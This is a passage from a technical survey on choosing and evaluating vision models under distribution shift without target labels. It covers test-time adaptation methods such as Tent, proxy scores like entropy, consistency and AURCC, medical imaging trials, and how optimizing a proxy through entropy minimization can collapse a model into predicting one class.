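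On DomainNet, source accuracy almost always ranked the unadapted network first, so a user selecting by it would have gained nothing from adaptation. With domain-adversarial training, for example, the selected models averaged 50.3% accuracy when 57.2% was available. Selecting by ClassAMI worked better on DomainNet with MCC, a method that trains the network to confuse the target classes less. The selected models averaged 60.9%, close to the 61.6% average of the best ones. But with another method, BNM, on a shift from plain to colored digits, selecting by ClassAMI gave 24.8%, far below the unadapted network's 57.6%.

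These losses also affect comparisons between training methods. In Saito and colleagues' test on classifying every pixel in street scenes, the best ADVENT model beat the best AdaptSeg model by 3.2 points. ADVENT's lead shrank to 0.7 points when SND chose both models, and AdaptSeg led by 3.7 points when entropy chose them.

### Choosing settings for test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, with only the incoming target data. *Tent* (2020) introduced a popular version that lowers the entropy of the predictions by adjusting the scale and shift of the network's normalized features. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) tested how well label-free scores work for choosing the learning rate and other settings of seven such methods, most of which had eight candidate settings.

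The table compares *Tent* with AdaContrast, which trains for consistency between altered copies of an image. Source accuracy is accuracy on source data after the model has adapted to the target. The last two columns use target labels.

| Method and target | No adaptation | Source accuracy | Entropy | Consistency | 100 labels | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent*, CIFAR-100 with corruption | 53.6% | 59.9% | 5.3% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
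| AdaContrast, CIFAR-100 with corruption | 53.6% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 38.0% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| *Tent*, ImageNet with corruption | 18.0% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet with corruption | 18.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% |

Entropy chose almost useless settings for Tent, which minimizes entropy, but good ones for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. Consistency did the reverse. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend a score that differs from the training objective: consistency for methods that minimize entropy, and SND for methods that train for consistency. They derived this rule from the same experiments, and it failed when they ran adaptation for longer. After ten passes through the target data, SND chose an AdaContrast model with 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

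Selecting by source accuracy reliably excluded the models that adaptation had ruined, but it usually missed the best setting. Its regret for EATA, another method that minimizes entropy, was 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 7.1 points on corrupted ImageNet images.

### Choosing with a few target labels

Choosing settings with 100 randomly selected target labels usually came within one point of the best setting's accuracy, but it didn't always beat a label-free choice. In 30 comparisons with choosing by source accuracy, it did better 16 times, tied twice and did worse 12 times. Its main benefit was avoiding very bad choices. For EATA on corrupted ImageNet images, settings tuned on another dataset gave 14.6% accuracy, settings chosen with 100 labels gave 32.3%, and the best setting gave 36.0%.

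Labeling 100 randomly chosen images is enough to reject a model with 5% accuracy, but not to separate two good models, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of images, the sample contains about ten disputed ones. With exactly ten, a model that is right on 60% of disputed images scores higher only 63% of the time. If all 100 labels go to disputed images, it scores higher about 97% of the time. With many candidates, the same reasoning favors labeling the images on which the leading models disagree.

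### Trials with medical images

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six foundation models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The labeled source data came from one of three American datasets (MIMIC, NIH or CheXpert), and the target was always PadChest, a Spanish one. They scored each model as follows:

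1. Sort the target images by predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into bins.
2. Label every image in a bin as healthy, add an equal number of source images with pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on the two groups. Measure its AUROC on held-out source images.
3. Repeat this with the bin labeled as pneumonia and healthy source images added.
4. Take the difference between the two results. A large difference suggests that the bin contains mostly one class, as it should if the model separates the classes well.

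The final score, AURCC, combines the differences across bins. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the models' true AUROC on the target for both AURCC, computed with ten bins, and AUROC on held-out source data. The models either matched images to text descriptions without further training (zero-shot) or had a small classifier trained on their features.

| Source | Model use | AURCC | Source AUROC |
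|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Zero-shot | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC | Trained classifier | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | Zero-shot | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| NIH | Trained classifier | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | Zero-shot | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| CheXpert | Trained classifier | 0.943 | 0.943 |

With six models, 0.943 means that two neighbors have swapped places. Each is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2, and

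1 − 6 · 2 / (6 · 35) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

No value between 0.943 and 1 is possible. If the swap is between the top two models, the user gets the second-best one. A swap lower down causes no regret. Larrea and colleagues report that, with trained classifiers, the swaps were among the intermediate models, which suggests that AURCC put the best model first, but they don't report regret.

Source AUROC ranked the models better in three rows and AURCC in two, with averages of 0.934 for source AUROC and 0.895 for AURCC. The rows aren't independent, because they all use the same target and the same six underlying models. Larrea and colleagues also used target labels to match the target's share of pneumonia cases to the source's when computing AURCC, so the trial doesn't test a change in how common the disease is.

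AURCC did better than source AUROC when few held-out source images were available. With 100 from NIH, its average coefficient was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUROC. But the set of labeled images used to train the classifiers and compute AURCC was not reduced, and for NIH it contained about 3,800 images. A hospital with only 100 labels in total would have far fewer for training and computing AURCC.

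Talks and colleagues ranked segmentation models, which outline structures in an image, by adding noise to the images and checking how much the outlines changed. One of their scores counts only pixels that the model marks as part of a structure before or after the noise is added, because the background would otherwise dominate. If the model marks 100 pixels each time and 80 are the same, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

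The consistency scores ranked 15 models that outline mitochondria with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.83 to 0.86 over four targets, depending on the score and the kind of disturbance. For seven models that outline cell nuclei, the average was 0.77 to 0.85. The nuclear norm, which ranked image classifiers well, reached only 0.20 and 0.17. On jaw scans from a public competition, the consistency scores ranked eight models with coefficients from 0.83 to 1.00. The scores were most wrong about models that marked nearly everything or nothing, because such outlines hardly change under disturbance.

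A hospital may care more about missed cases than about accuracy, and a proxy for accuracy may not work for missed cases. Flühmann and colleagues found that average confidence estimated precision and F1 very poorly for chest X-ray classifiers, even without a shift. Versions of ATC and DoC that treat positive and negative predictions separately did better. Even so, the methods' accuracy estimates were off by about 5 points on average at new hospitals, compared with 0.7 points on data from the original source.

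### Choosing the maximum of a noisy score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A mild form occurs whenever someone picks the model with the highest of many noisy scores, because that model tends to have an error that raised its score as well as high accuracy.

Suppose the candidates' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A proxy estimates each accuracy with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3 points. On average, the results are:

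| Candidates | Highest score | True accuracy of that model | Best accuracy in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| 100 | 89.0% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.7% | 83.6% | 86.5% |

As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the chosen model's accuracy by more, and regret rises from 1.4 to 2.9 points. But the chosen model still gets better, so a larger search is worthwhile if it takes few resources.

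This changes if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose each candidate also has a 1% chance of being a model that predicts one class for every input, with 50% accuracy and a score of 99%. A pool of ten contains such a model about 10% of the time, a pool of 100 about 63%, and a pool of 1,000 almost always. The chosen model's average accuracy is then about 79%, 62% and 50%, respectively. Searching a larger pool now makes the choice worse, even though the proxy ranks the other 99% as well as before.

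### Training on the score

Training a model on a proxy optimizes the proxy more strongly than selecting a model by it, because training can create new errors, while selection can only pick up errors already present in the candidate models. *Tent* warned that too much progress on a proxy task could harm the main task, but exempted its own entropy objective.

A two-class model shows the problem. Let z be the difference between an image's tumor and normal logits, and p the predicted probability of tumor. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is

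−z · p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy therefore moves z further from zero. The training doesn't use the true label, so it makes each prediction more certain, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

It can also turn right predictions into wrong ones, because all images share the same weights. Suppose 50 of 100 patches contain tumor. The model gives 15 of those 50 a tumor probability of 0.7 and the other 85 patches a probability of 0.3, so its accuracy is 65%. Training adjusts a single number b, which is added to z for every patch. Each of the 85 patches pushes b down by 0.178 and each of the 15 pushes it up by 0.178, so the average push is −0.12. As b falls, the 85 predictions become more certain and the 15 less so. Once b is below −0.85, the model labels every patch normal, and its confidence approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 50%.

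Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues observed this on Camelyon17 in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026). They trained a network on one hospital's slides and adapted it to others, where about half of the patches were normal. At hospital 5, the network labeled 85% of patches normal before adaptation and 100% afterward. At hospital 4, the share labeled normal fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. Adjusting a single shared number can't explain this improvement, but a real network has many adjustable parameters, which can also move the two classes apart.

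In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) explain why the same training can first help and then do harm. They ran *Tent* for up to 50,000 steps on corrupted ImageNet images, and the images' features formed tighter clusters throughout. At first, these clusters stayed close to the average features of the training classes, and accuracy rose. Later they drifted away, and accuracy fell. The number of steps before the decline differed between datasets. Falling entropy cannot be used to predict the decline, because the training lowers entropy in both phases.

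The early gains don't depend on strengthening predictions that are already right. When Press and colleagues removed every image the network initially classified correctly, adaptation still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they kept all the images.

Optimizing a proxy moderately can therefore be useful. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, *Tent* with its best settings raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 18.0% to 31.4%. But it gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, and on DomainNet its best setting was 2.5 points worse than no adaptation. Training for flatness can also raise target accuracy, even though sharpness ranks finished models poorly.

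Changing the objective can also prevent the collapse into one class. Nielen and colleagues give each predicted class the same total weight in the entropy loss. In the example with 100 patches, the upward and downward pushes on b would then cancel. Across all pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, equal weighting raised a ResNet's average accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, while *Tent* reached only 87.9% because it collapsed on many pairs. The correction is less reliable when images of the same class arrive together. With a vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet images grouped this way, its default version reached 42.2% and *Tent* reached 53.0%. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), most methods that keep adapting over time still build on entropy minimization, usually combined with other objectives.

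### Comparing models after such training

If entropy minimization makes a model more confident but less accurate, average confidence ranks it above the original model. Higher confidence may well go with higher accuracy among models that never trained on that score, but the relation doesn't have to hold once training has raised confidence directly.

The same problem affects other proxies. Training for invariance can produce a trivially small penalty, and domain-adversarial training made Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound less reliable. Talks and colleagues found the problem with consistency on one of four mitochondria datasets. The Spearman coefficient was 0.24 after adaptation with a method that trains for consistency, compared with 0.47 after a method that doesn't. A few models had learned to consistently outline the wrong structures. On the other three datasets, the coefficient stayed above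 0.8 after consistency training.

Training can inflate a proxy's accuracy estimate even when it doesn't optimize the proxy directly. Press and colleagues estimate accuracy by running entropy minimization on a model and counting how many of its predictions change, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. Fewer changes produce a higher estimate. For a ResNet-50 on 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for COT and 11.81 for ATC. They didn't test ranking. A model already trained with entropy minimization would probably change fewer predictions and get a higher estimate, even if that training hadn't made it more accurate.
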